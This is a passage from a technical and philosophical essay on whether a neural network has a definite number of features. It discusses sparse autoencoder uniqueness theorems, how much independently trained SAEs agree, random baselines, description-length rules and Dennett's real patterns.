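$$x = Dc = (DQ)(Q^{-1}c).$$

The columns of $DQ$ are new directions, and $Q^{-1}c$ lists their activities. If the old directions stand for "cat" and "car", one choice of $Q$ gives "cat + car" and "cat − car" instead. Both descriptions reconstruct every vector equally well, so more data won't help us choose between them.

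Psychologists met the same problem in factor analysis, which explains scores on many tests by a few underlying factors. To solve it, Louis Thurstone looked for a rotation with "simple structure", in which each test depends on only a few factors. Varimax is a later method of choosing the rotation. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, argue that it makes factors easier to interpret because it performs statistical inference.

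Since $Q$ is a square matrix, $DQ$ has as many columns as $D$. This freedom changes which features we find but not how many, much like Quine's proxy functions. In superposition, though, there are more directions than dimensions, and we can often add or drop directions and still rebuild every vector, so the number of features is undetermined too.

Assumptions about the data can leave only one possible set of features. Suppose that the features vary independently of each other and on the same scale. If their activities all follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, the data form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. But if at most one of them is Gaussian, only one set of directions fits, up to relabelling and rescaling. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) restates this 1994 result by Pierre Comon. The result requires no more features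 than dimensions, so it doesn't cover superposition, for which researchers rely on sparsity.

### How sparsity can restore uniqueness

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent subset, that is, the smallest group of directions in which one is a weighted sum of the others. David Donoho and Michael Elad showed in 2003 that a code $c$ is the unique sparsest code for its vector if

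$$\|c\|_0 < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{spark}(D),$$

where $\|c\|_0$ is the number of active items. The proof is short. Suppose that another code $c'$, with no more active items than $c$, rebuilds the same vector. Then $D(c-c')=0$. The difference $c-c'$ has fewer non-zero entries than the spark, and no group of directions that small can cancel out, so all the entries must be zero and the codes are the same.

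Take three unit-length directions in a plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Any two are independent, but all three are dependent, because the middle one is the sum of the other two. The spark is therefore 3, and the theorem covers codes with one active item. If a vector lies along one of the three directions, we can recover which one. With two active items we can't, since

$$d_1 + d_2 = 2d_1 + d_3 .$$

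Both codes have two active items and no negative activities. An SAE's usual sparsity penalty is lower for the left-hand code, which has a total activity of 2 instead of 3. But if the vector came from $d_1$ and $d_3$, minimizing the penalty would give the wrong code.

Latents for compound features lower a dictionary's spark. If a dictionary has latents for blue, for square and for blue square, and the blue-square direction is a scaled sum of the other two, its spark is at most 3. The theorem then guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one active latent, but an SAE typically has dozens or hundreds active at once.

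Calculating the spark of a large dictionary is impractical because the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Researchers can instead calculate a lower bound of $1+1/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the largest cosine similarity between any two directions, ignoring signs. A single pair of latents with a similarity of 0.5 reduces the bound to 3, which again covers only one active latent. Latents that tile a curve often have neighbours at least this similar. The true spark may be much higher than the bound, so a low bound doesn't show that uniqueness fails.

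### From a unique code to a unique dictionary

Donoho and Elad's theorem takes the dictionary as given, so we can't use it to choose a dictionary. In the example of the nine coloured shapes, the theorem applies both to a dictionary of six separate latents and to one of nine combined latents, and a blue square has a unique sparsest code in each.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, address the harder question of when the data fix the dictionary too. This needs stronger conditions, because the data have to be varied enough to rule out other dictionaries. The version in Squires and Ravikumar assumes that:

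- every activation vector is a linear combination of the dictionary's directions;
- at most $s$ items are active at once;
- the spark is greater than $2s$;
- every combination of up to $s$ items can occur, with strengths that vary continuously.

Any two dictionaries of the same size that meet these conditions and generate the same distribution of activation vectors are identical up to relabelling and rescaling. Because the theorem takes the number of items as given, it establishes which items they are but not how many there are.

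In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) allow the size of the dictionary to vary. They compare only dictionaries whose sparse codes are recoverable, a condition similar to the one on the spark. Suppose that a dictionary of $M$ directions rebuilds every vector exactly with at most $K$ active at a time, and that every combination of $K$ occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that no other dictionary can rebuild every vector exactly with fewer than $K$ active at a time, and that any smaller dictionary that does so needs at least $2K$ active directions for some vectors. So if such a dictionary exists, its size isn't just the researcher's choice.

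The theorem doesn't apply to the coloured shapes because those data aren't varied enough. No input is both red and blue, and blue always has the same strength. The shapes are therefore not a counterexample, even though the dictionary of nine needs one active latent where the dictionary of six needs two.

Ordinary SAEs have no such guarantee, because their training doesn't enforce the spark condition. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking the condition after training, using the lower bound. They caution that passing this check shows only that a dictionary is unique among models that meet the assumptions.

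### Training the same SAE twice

If the data determine one set of features and training finds it, two SAEs trained on the same data should contain the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The SAEs differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights.

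They then paired the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder's vectors and once with the decoder's, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The similarities fell into a high group and a low group, which makes the threshold less arbitrary.

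More training runs don't produce a stable total either. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Across all nine, about 103,000 latents appeared only once, more than three times the number in any one SAE. The unmatched share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

The unmatched latents aren't all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use this description to predict quite accurately where it would fire. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE had almost nothing in common with it. On average, though, latents that appeared in more of the SAEs were easier to describe.

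These results look very different from the 94% overlap that Leask and colleagues found between two SAEs for GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier work of this kind used smaller dictionaries and the older sparsity penalty. In their own tests, SAEs trained with that penalty overlapped more than top-k SAEs. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides activation space in a useful way but doesn't give a universal list of features. They attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local optima (solutions that no small adjustment improves). If they are right about the cause, the disagreement doesn't show that the network lacks a unique set of features, because the uniqueness theorems apply to dictionaries that fit the data exactly, and an SAE at a poor local optimum doesn't. Some of the disagreement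 may also come from SAEs tiling the same curves differently.

### Known features and random baselines

To test whether training can miss a unique answer, we need data with known features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated such data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each vector. They gave the SAEs the right dictionary size and number of active latents.

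This problem had a unique answer. Among random directions in 100 dimensions, any 100 are linearly independent, so the spark is 101, and every vector with up to 50 active features has a unique sparsest code. Yet three of the four types of SAE failed to find the features. When all the features were equally common, a batch top-k SAE, which sets the number of active latents for a whole batch of vectors, recovered 3 of the 3,200, while an ordinary top-k SAE recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the top-k SAE recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%. The recovered features were largely the most common ones.

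In that more realistic case, all four types still explained 71% of the variance. But the uniqueness theorems require exact reconstruction, and many wrong dictionaries can explain that much of the variance.

Nobody has the true list of a language model's features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normally trained SAEs with deliberately restricted ones. One baseline kept the decoder's directions fixed at random values while the rest of the SAE learned, and another did the same with the encoder's directions. A third let the decoder's directions move, but only while their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at or above 0.8. If the usual tests show whether an SAE has found real features, normal SAEs should do much better on them than these baselines.

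The results below are for batch top-k SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time, on Google's Gemma 2 2B. "Concept prediction" is the accuracy of predicting a property of a text, such as its language or topic, from a single latent; guessing scores 0.50. "Causal editing" measures whether one can change a single fact, such as Paris being in France, without disturbing others, such as people there speaking French.

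| | Normal training | Decoder near random start | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Concept prediction | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines "match" normal SAEs is too strong. In their own statistical tests, across two models and several types of baseline, normal SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for concept prediction and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

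The baseline that looks best is also less random than it seems. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach a similarity of 0.6 to almost any direction we choose. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activation vectors typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. So this SAE could have learned a good deal about the network's features. The fully random decoder is a fairer test, and it does clearly worse on reconstruction and editing.

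Even so, its score for concept prediction is close to that of a normal SAE. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance. Showing that individual latents predict concepts therefore doesn't show that they are the network's own units, let alone that the dictionary contains the right number of them.

### Which features should persist?

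Peng and colleagues take a more optimistic view of the same kind of evidence. They assume that a set of atomic features exists and prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE with fewer latents than there are atomic features should still recover the ones that are most common in its training data. A larger SAE should recover the same features and add rarer ones. SAEs would then differ mostly in their rare features and compounds.

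The proof requires, among other things, that no atom always accompanies another and that the number of active latents is right. Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs on 90 million texts, with dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072.

The first prediction is that many latents in a small SAE reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger sizes.

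The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Pairs of such SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For comparison, the team used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Its directions overlapped by at most 15%, and usually by about 1%. Similar data alone therefore don't explain the agreement between the SAEs.

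The third prediction is that a broad latent lost to feature splitting as an SAE grows will return as the SAE grows further. If a broad feature and the narrower features it splits into are all atoms, a large enough SAE should contain them all. A latent for words starting with "a" did return in this way. However, it no longer disappeared in the first place when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest. Some feature splitting may therefore come from allowing too few active latents, in which case we learn little about the network from it.

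These are successes, since a small SAE's latents might not have survived in the larger ones. But the theory predicts only that "many" will. If the frequencies of the atoms fall off with the square of their rank, the proof guarantees a number of shared features that grows with the square root of the dictionary size. For 4,096 latents, that is 64 times an unknown constant. An overlap of 10% would have been as compatible with the theorem as 70%. Peng and colleagues also tested only embedding models, and the results may not carry over to the inner layers of a model that generates text.

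If the theory is right, there is a definite number of atoms, and larger SAEs find more of them. Peng and colleagues describe that number as unknown and probably very large.

### Choosing a framework or testing a hypothesis

Each of these theorems proves that only one set of features fits the activation vectors if a process of an assumed kind generated them. Someone who thinks that feature counts are relative to a framework can accept every proof and reply that assuming a kind of process already means choosing a framework.

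There is a good case for this reply. Squires and Ravikumar define uniqueness relative to a class of models and a rule for which differences to ignore. Without both, "these features are unique" is incomplete, just as Frege's request for the number of "these" is incomplete until we say what to count. Different classes give different numbers for the same data. We can describe the nine coloured shapes as nine clusters, as combinations of six directions, or as two variables with three values each. Mathematicians have proved uniqueness theorems for clusters, independent variables and sparse codes, so supporters of each description could claim that theirs is the only solution of its kind. The theorems settle only what Carnap calls internal questions, and leave open the external question of which class to use.

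Sometimes we can't decide between two models, however much data we collect. Squires and Ravikumar give an example in which we observe two states, $u$ and $v$, each half the time. There might be two equally common hidden concepts, one that always produces $u$ and one that always produces $v$. Or one concept might be present three quarters of the time, producing $u$ in two thirds of those cases and $v$ in the others, while a second concept is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces $v$. Both models predict the same observations. Joshi and colleagues conclude from such ambiguities that a proof of identifiability shows what structure we can recover with the evidence and interventions we have, not which entities exist.

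The opposing case starts from the fact that an assumption about sparsity can be false. In the example of three directions in a plane, if only one is active at a time, every data point lies on one of three rays, and we can check this against the data. If two may be active, the directions can account for any point between 0 and 120 degrees, so the assumption excludes much less. The codes also stop being unique in this second case.

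The same connection holds in higher dimensions. When there are more directions than dimensions in a space of $d$ dimensions, the spark is at most $d+1$, so it can exceed $2s$ only if $s$ is no more than half of $d$. Vectors that each use so few of a finite set of directions fill only a vanishingly small part of the space. A sparsity assumption strong enough to guarantee a unique answer is therefore a claim about the data that would be false for almost any other arrangement of points. Adopting a new vocabulary involves no such claim, so nobody could refute the language that counts every sum of objects by looking at Putnam's three individuals.

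Joshi and colleagues offer an example that fits this second view at least as well as their own. Two iron filings, one of them magnetised, may look and weigh the same, so we need a magnet to tell them apart. What we can discover depends on our tools, but the filing was magnetised before anyone brought a magnet near it. With a network, too, we can go beyond observing activation vectors by changing them or by writing new inputs that separate two features which normally occur together.

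The hypothesis is harder to test in practice than in theory, because real SAEs don't reconstruct activation vectors exactly. The normal SAE in the table above leaves 15% of the variance unexplained. The rest might be noise, rare features that the dictionary is too small to include, or structure that isn't sparse and linear. Squires and Ravikumar list as an open problem what follows from uniqueness theorems when no model in the assumed class fits exactly. Several classes may each fit approximately, and then choosing the sparse one begins to look like a choice of framework after all.

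The word "assumption" covers two separate claims here. The first is that a layer's activation vectors lie close to combinations of a few directions from a fixed set. This is an empirical hypothesis, and it could be true of one layer and false of another. The second is that we should call those directions the network's features. No theorem establishes the second claim. But if the first is true and no rival class of models fits as well, that fact favours the sparse framework, just as the change of colour in Sider's fluid favours one way of dividing it. The persistence that Peng and colleagues found gives some support to the first claim for the most common features. The claim remains largely untested for rare features, where trained SAEs disagree most. Where a curve fits better than separate directions, as with character counts, a sparse code would be the wrong description even if it were unique.

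## Rules for choosing the number of features

Most uniqueness theorems take the number of features as given, so anyone who trains a dictionary still has to choose its size. The choice would do little harm if a larger dictionary only added items to a smaller one. Singular value decomposition has this property. It finds the direction that accounts for as much of the data as possible, then repeatedly adds the direction, at right angles to all the earlier ones, that accounts for as much as possible of what is left. Asking for an eleventh direction therefore leaves the first ten unchanged. But the method can't return more directions than there are dimensions, so it can't recover all the features in superposition, where features outnumber dimensions.

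*Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) discusses non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative numbers in the directions or their activities. If researchers use this method to find 37 features, the result need not contain the 36 they would get by looking for 36, so finding the true features may depend on choosing the right number. Researchers who applied the method to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, tried a range of numbers and settled on 36. SAEs have the same problem, because latents split and combine as the dictionary grows. Researchers choose a dictionary size by looking at reconstruction and sparsity, description length, the match with human concepts, or performance on a task.

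### Reconstruction and sparsity

The most common comparison is how well different SAEs reconstruct activation vectors with a given number of active latents. As a rule for choosing the dictionary size, it has an absurd winner. Take any activation vectors $x_1,\dots,x_N$ that point in different directions, and give the dictionary one latent of length 1 for each, $d_j = x_j/\|x_j\|$. Let the encoder keep only the latent with the largest dot product. If $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between $x_j$ and $d_i$, then

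$$x_j\cdot d_i = \|x_j\|\cos\theta_{ij},$$

which is largest when $i=j$. The latent $d_j$ then has activity $\|x_j\|$, and the output is exactly $x_j$. No dictionary can improve on zero error with one active latent, yet this one would work just as well on random numbers. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, make the same point about an infinitely wide dictionary with latents in every direction, which they call "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

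Nobody will train a dictionary that large, but the rule favours larger dictionaries even at small sizes, as when it selects nine latents over six for the coloured shapes. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a formula to the errors of SAEs trained on GPT-4. With 32 active latents, it implies that each doubling of the dictionary removes about 11% of the error above a floor of about 20% of the variance. They suggest that unstructured noise might explain the floor. But a wide enough dictionary can reconstruct noise too, so the formula must stop holding somewhere beyond the sizes they tested. Within the tested range, the rule selects the largest dictionary one can train, which for them had 16 million latents.

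Gao and colleagues add that comparing errors across dictionary sizes is unfair, because more information can pass through a larger dictionary. Picking one latent out of 16 million conveys about 24 bits, and picking one out of 16,000 conveys about 14, but each counts as one active latent under the rule.

### Description length

Description length takes account of that difference. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending activation vectors to a friend. The friend receives the dictionary once, and then a code for each vector that lists which latents are active and how strongly. The description length is the total number of bits in the dictionary and the codes. The researcher decides how much error to tolerate and picks the SAE with the shortest description within that limit.

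If $L_0$ latents are active out of $D$, and each activity takes $B$ bits, the code for one vector takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

bits. A larger dictionary usually lowers $L_0$ but raises $\log_2 D$, so the best size may lie somewhere in the middle. For GPT-2, with 7 bits per number, sending all 768 entries of a vector takes 5,376 bits. An SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, needs 1,405. At the sparse extreme, Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and report 13,993 bits. That figure seems to be a slip. Identifying the latent takes 1,999 bits and stating its activity takes 7, and they multiplied these numbers where their own formula adds them. The correct figure of about 2,006 is still longer than the SAE's, although the comparison flatters the SAE, which loses 7% of the variance.

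A dictionary with one latent for each vector in the data is a stronger competitor. For a billion vectors, a 30-bit code is enough to identify each one. This dictionary fails only because of the bits needed to send the dictionary itself. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of the figures above, since a dictionary of fixed size adds very few bits per vector when there are plenty of data. But this one grows with the data. Each latent takes 5,376 bits to state and is used for only one vector, so the total is about 5,406 bits per vector, slightly more than sending the vectors as they are.

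To test the rule, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and compared those with about the same error. Narrow SAEs had latents for small fragments of digits, and wide ones had latents that looked like whole digits from the collection. The SAE that gave the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. This is encouraging because most people would call strokes the parts of a digit, and the rule contains nothing about strokes. Ayonrinde and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on artificial data in which the trend in a related measure, entropy, changed at the correct number of features.

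### Six latents, nine or three

In the coloured shapes example, suppose first that all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes are equally common. With nine latents, the sender identifies one of nine combinations, which takes $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits. With six, the sender identifies one of three colours and one of three shapes, which takes $\log_2 3+\log_2 3 = 3.17$ bits. The codes are equally long, so the rule gives the size of the smaller dictionary, six.

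Now suppose that the data contain only red circles, green squares and blue triangles, all equally common. Three latents, one for each combination, need $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits per input. Six latents need 3.17 bits if the sender states colour and shape separately. The sender could state only the colour and let the friend infer the shape, but would still have to send six directions instead of three. The rule therefore now gives three features, even if the network is the same and only the researcher's choice of inputs has changed. The network's response to a green triangle might show which count is right, but a rule that uses only the data in hand can't take that response into account.

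The tie at 3.17 bits also depends on the code. It assumes that the friend already knows that every input has exactly one colour and one shape. Ayonrinde and colleagues' own procedure adds up a separate cost for each latent. For a latent that is either off or on at a fixed strength, and is on with probability $p$, the average cost is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Encoding six latents that are each active a third of the time takes $6\,H(1/3)=5.51$ bits, while encoding nine that are each active a ninth of the time takes $9\,H(1/9)=4.53$ bits.

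| Combinations in the data | How the code works | Three latents | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | Uses the fact that each input has one colour and one shape | – | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| All nine | Treats each latent separately | – | 5.51 | 4.53 |
| Three | Names the combination, or the colour and the shape | 1.58 | 3.17 | – |
| Three | Treats each latent separately | 2.75 | 5.51 | – |

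With the separate code, using nine latents instead of six saves 0.98 bits per input but requires three more directions. At GPT-2's dimensions and 7 bits per number, describing those directions takes 16,128 bits, and the savings exceed that after about 16,500 inputs. The rule therefore gives six latents for a small sample and nine for a large one. There is a reason to use the separate code, since Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that an explanation is interpretable only if one can understand each latent without considering the others. But this requirement comes from the people reading the explanation, and the network need not meet it.

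Description length is still a better guide than sparsity to when a dictionary should add a latent for a combination of features. Suppose that two features, A and B, are each present in a tenth of inputs. A dictionary can have latents for A and B only, or three latents for "A without B", "B without A" and "both". The three-latent version always has fewer active latents on average. If A and B are independent, however, it takes slightly more bits than the two-latent version, 0.95 against 0.94. If they have a correlation of 0.5, it takes fewer, 0.84 against 0.94. Under description length, whether the count is two or three therefore depends on how the features occur together in the data.

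Training can also choose the number itself, if the loss includes a charge for each item. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) minimises

$$\|X-DR\|_F^2+\lambda_1\|R\|_1+\sum_k\|r_k\|_\infty ,$$

where $X$ contains the data, $D$ the dictionary, $R$ all the activities and $r_k$ the activities of item $k$. The last term charges each item for its highest activity anywhere in the data, so an unused item costs nothing and training can drop it. For $N$ coloured shapes and directions of length 1, six latents cost $2\lambda_1N+6$ and nine cost $\sqrt2\,\lambda_1N+9\sqrt2$. Nine become cheaper once $\lambda_1N$ exceeds about 11.5. With $\lambda_1=0.01$, that happens at about 1,150 inputs. The researcher no longer picks the number directly but still picks $\lambda_1$.

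The shortest description also depends on which kinds of unit the code allows. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose units are small blocks of directions that switch on together, which suit curves and surfaces better. For DINOv3, an image model from Meta, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size tested, and blocks of two to four dimensions did best. A comparison of single directions alone would also have found a shortest description, but with a different number of units.

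### Real patterns and rival patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used compression to define when a pattern exists. He wanted to know whether beliefs are real, and started with a simpler case, a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few dots out of place, it is much shorter to describe the bars and list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He also considers giving every possible picture a name and sending only the name, but there are so many possible pictures that the names would be as long as the lists. Using one latent per activation vector saves nothing for the same reason.

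This is a weaker test than Ayonrinde and colleagues', because a description can be shorter than the full list without being the shortest. Six latents and nine latents both pass it. Dennett accepts that there can be more than one real pattern in the same data. He imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one that also predicts some of what Jones treats as noise. Both do better than chance and get rich.

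If we need an exact copy of the picture, we can check whether Brown's pattern is better than Jones's by comparing the total lengths of their descriptions. Suppose Jones is wrong about 25% of the 900 dots and Brown about 5%. Listing Jones's exceptions takes about 730 bits and listing Brown's about 258, so Brown's description is shorter overall unless his pattern takes at least 472 bits more to state. If we don't need an exact copy, as we often don't, the comparison depends on how much error we accept. Dennett thinks the choice can then depend on how dangerous errors are and how much effort we can put into calculation. Similarly, an SAE has a shortest description only after the researcher has decided how much error to accept.

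Dennett's argument extends the case for relative counts to dictionaries that lose different information, which Hirsch's argument doesn't cover. Dennett thinks two people can see different patterns in the same data, count different parts of it as noise, and even make different predictions, without any deeper fact making one of the patterns correct. This is why he rejects Davidson's comparison of such patterns to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. His argument doesn't show that every pair of patterns lacks a deeper fact of this kind, and he grants that one interpretation may turn out to do better on new cases.

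*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a more demanding test, based on the length of the shortest program that interprets a physical system as having the pattern. This would rule out patterns that come mostly from an elaborate interpretation. It would not obviously decide between six latents and nine, because a short program can translate either set into the other when all nine combinations occur.

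### Matching human concepts

Many researchers judge a dictionary by whether its latents match concepts that people already have. Gao and colleagues, for example, collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment, and looked for the latent that best predicted the answers to each task. They admit this relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, try to state the goal behind such tests. They want latents to be "atomic interpretable units", basic items to which an explanation can assign responsibility for what a model does. Their framework has five criteria:

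- no two latents stand for the same concept;
- every concept has a latent;
- each latent stands for only one concept;
- there are no dead latents;
- few latents are active on any one input.

Together, the first four require a one-to-one match between latents and concepts, so the right dictionary size is the number of concepts, which Zhang and Wang call $n_{\text{ideal}}$. A smaller dictionary must omit some concepts or combine several in one latent, and a larger one must contain dead or duplicate latents.

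But this only replaces counting latents with counting concepts. If our list contains three colours and three shapes, $n_{\text{ideal}}$ is six, and if it contains nine coloured shapes, it is nine. Either dictionary meets all five criteria for its own list. Zhang and Wang recognise that the number depends on the list, since they define matching for a concept set "fixed at a stated explanatory granularity". They add that inferring a real model's true concept set would require training an SAE whose size is already close to the true number, and at a level of detail that people can check. Someone who doesn't know the number therefore can't use this method to find it.

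The framework is still useful for finding faults in existing dictionaries. Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs, paying special attention to dominant latents, which account for the largest share of total activity. A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled latent, then used it to rank three new examples by how strongly the latent responded. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The ranking was correct 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small and wasn't significant for two of the seven types of SAE, but it goes against the expectation that the most active latents should be the clearest.

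Dominant latents also had more duplicates. When Zhang and Wang counted pairs of latents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, a latent in the top quarter typically belonged to 1.64 times as many pairs as the average latent. In one pair they examined closely, from Pythia 160M, one latent responded to "the" and the other to words such as "whose". The first was active 316 times in their sample and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Yet their directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations changed its predictions in nearly the same way. The latents are two features if features are distinguished by when they are active, but they look more like one if the test is their effect on the model. A similarity threshold of 0.7 would count them as one feature, and a threshold of 0.75 would count them as two.

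### Choosing by task

Leask and colleagues consider the choice of dictionary size subjective and recommend trying several sizes on the task at hand. This rule works even if there is no true number of features, but it requires a way to score success and only allows a choice among sizes that someone has trained.

Different measures can also favour different settings of the same SAE. Gao and colleagues found that allowing more latents to be active made latents harder to describe by simple token patterns. But up to a point, it also improved the recovery of known concepts and made removing one latent affect fewer of the model's predictions. A researcher who wants readable labels may therefore choose a different setting from one who wants to make precise changes. Larger dictionaries did better on most of these measures throughout the range tested, so in practice the size may depend on the budget.

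| Rule | What one optimises | What one takes for granted | Number that results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction and sparsity | Error for a given number of active latents | The size of the dictionary costs nothing | The largest affordable size |
| Description length | Total bits for codes and dictionary | A sample of data, a type of code and a tolerated error | Three, six or nine for the coloured shapes, depending on those choices |
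| Human concepts | One-to-one match between latents and concepts | A list of concepts at a given level of detail | The length of the list |
| Task | Score on the task | A task, a measure and a set of trained dictionaries | The best size tried, which may differ between tasks |

### Would agreement between the rules matter?

If several rules gave the same number of features for a network, that might be evidence that the number is a fact about the network. The more independent the rules were, the stronger the evidence would be. The physicist Jean Perrin used similar reasoning in the early twentieth century, when he compared about a dozen ways of estimating how many molecules a given amount of a substance contains. The methods relied on phenomena as different as the blue of the sky and radioactive decay, and their rough agreement persuaded most of the remaining sceptics that molecules exist.

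Three rules can each give six features for the coloured shapes. Description length gives six if the code uses colour and shape, a list of ordinary words gives six, and the task of predicting an input's colour from a single latent might also give six. But all three depend on the assumption that colour and shape are the relevant categories, so their agreement would reflect our categories more than the network. Without that assumption built into the code, description length favours nine features for any large sample.

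Ayonrinde and colleagues noticed a less artificial case in which two of the rules set roughly the same upper limit. In their experiments on handwritten digits, description length started to rise at close to the dictionary size where dead latents started to multiply. They didn't test this systematically and thought it might depend on the dataset. The two changes may also have a common cause, since both could appear when training runs out of patterns that recur often enough to be worth a latent.

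Agreement between the rules would be more convincing if it persisted when each rule's assumptions changed. If description length gave the same number of features across a wide range of tolerances, samples and codes, and the resulting dictionary also did best on tasks as different as labelling and editing, it would be hard to maintain that the facts favour no criterion. The results for language models so far point the other way, since the best dictionary size varies with the task and the error keeps falling as dictionaries grow.

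Disagreement between rules is limited evidence against a fixed number of features, because a rule can be bad. Reconstruction with sparsity is a bad rule, so its preference for nine latents gives us no reason to doubt the six. Even complete agreement could be misleading if every rule relied on the same limited evidence. Description length and reconstruction usually depend only on the activation vectors of one layer, and a match with human concepts adds only what people find meaningful. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that a dictionary could meet all their criteria without showing that later layers use its units.

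## Functional role: letting the network's own computation pick the units

Someone who believes in a definite number of features can set aside the usual rules for choosing a dictionary and look instead at what the network does with its activations. This suggests the following argument:

1. Later parts of a network respond to some differences between activation vectors and ignore others.
2. The trained weights settle which differences matter, whatever an observer finds useful.
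3. A network's features are the units on which its own computation operates.
4. Only one set of units fits that description.
5. So the facts privilege one framework, and the features it counts are the features the network has.

The first two premises are hard to deny. The third is a proposal about what "feature" should mean, and it's attractive because it gives a reason to prefer one framework without appealing to anyone's interests. The fourth premise raises most of the difficulty.

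Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a view of this kind. They hold that a trained network contains an "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned, and argue that this account is unique. They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that it gives the same activations as the network at every layer, which excludes explanations that match only the outputs. But six latents and nine latents both reconstruct the vectors for the coloured shapes exactly, so both seem to pass. To choose between them, we need to know what the next layer does with a blue square.

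### Reading a blue square

A typical neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in an activation vector, adds an offset and outputs zero if the result is negative. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has weights $d_{\text{blue}}+d_{\text{square}}$. Its weighted sum is 2 for a blue square, 1 for a blue circle or a red square, and 0 for a red circle. With an offset of −1.5, the neuron is active only for blue squares.

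If the next layer has one such neuron for each combination of colour and shape, it seems to use nine units. If it has neurons only for single colours and single shapes, it uses six, and if it has both kinds, fifteen. The activation vectors are the same in all three cases, so no rule based only on those vectors could tell the cases apart, but one that also used the weights could.

We still have to choose how to describe the network with nine combination neurons. We can say that the earlier layer represents blue squares and the next layer reads them, or that the earlier layer represents blue and square separately and the next layer combines them. Both descriptions agree on every weight and activation.

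We also can't just count every direction that a later neuron reads. If 3,072 neurons read a vector with 768 entries, that rule gives up to 3,072 features, one per neuron, so a polysemantic neuron would again count as a single feature. We need a way to group or divide what the neurons read.

### Meaning as use, and knowledge without a feature

The idea that a feature's meaning is its use in the network echoes Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. This idea explains why a list of the texts that activate a latent may not show what the latent is for. Suppose a network repeats an operation several times and counts the repetitions. The counter has a definite function, but it may not match anything in the text, in which case we could understand it only by finding the process it controls.

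Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this idea to the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory of representation. As they explain it, what a state represents depends on both what causes it and what later parts of the system do with it. The state must play a reliable role in the system's successful behaviour, and it can acquire that role through learning, design or evolution. They conclude that we need mechanistic analysis to find out which internal states are the vehicles of representation.

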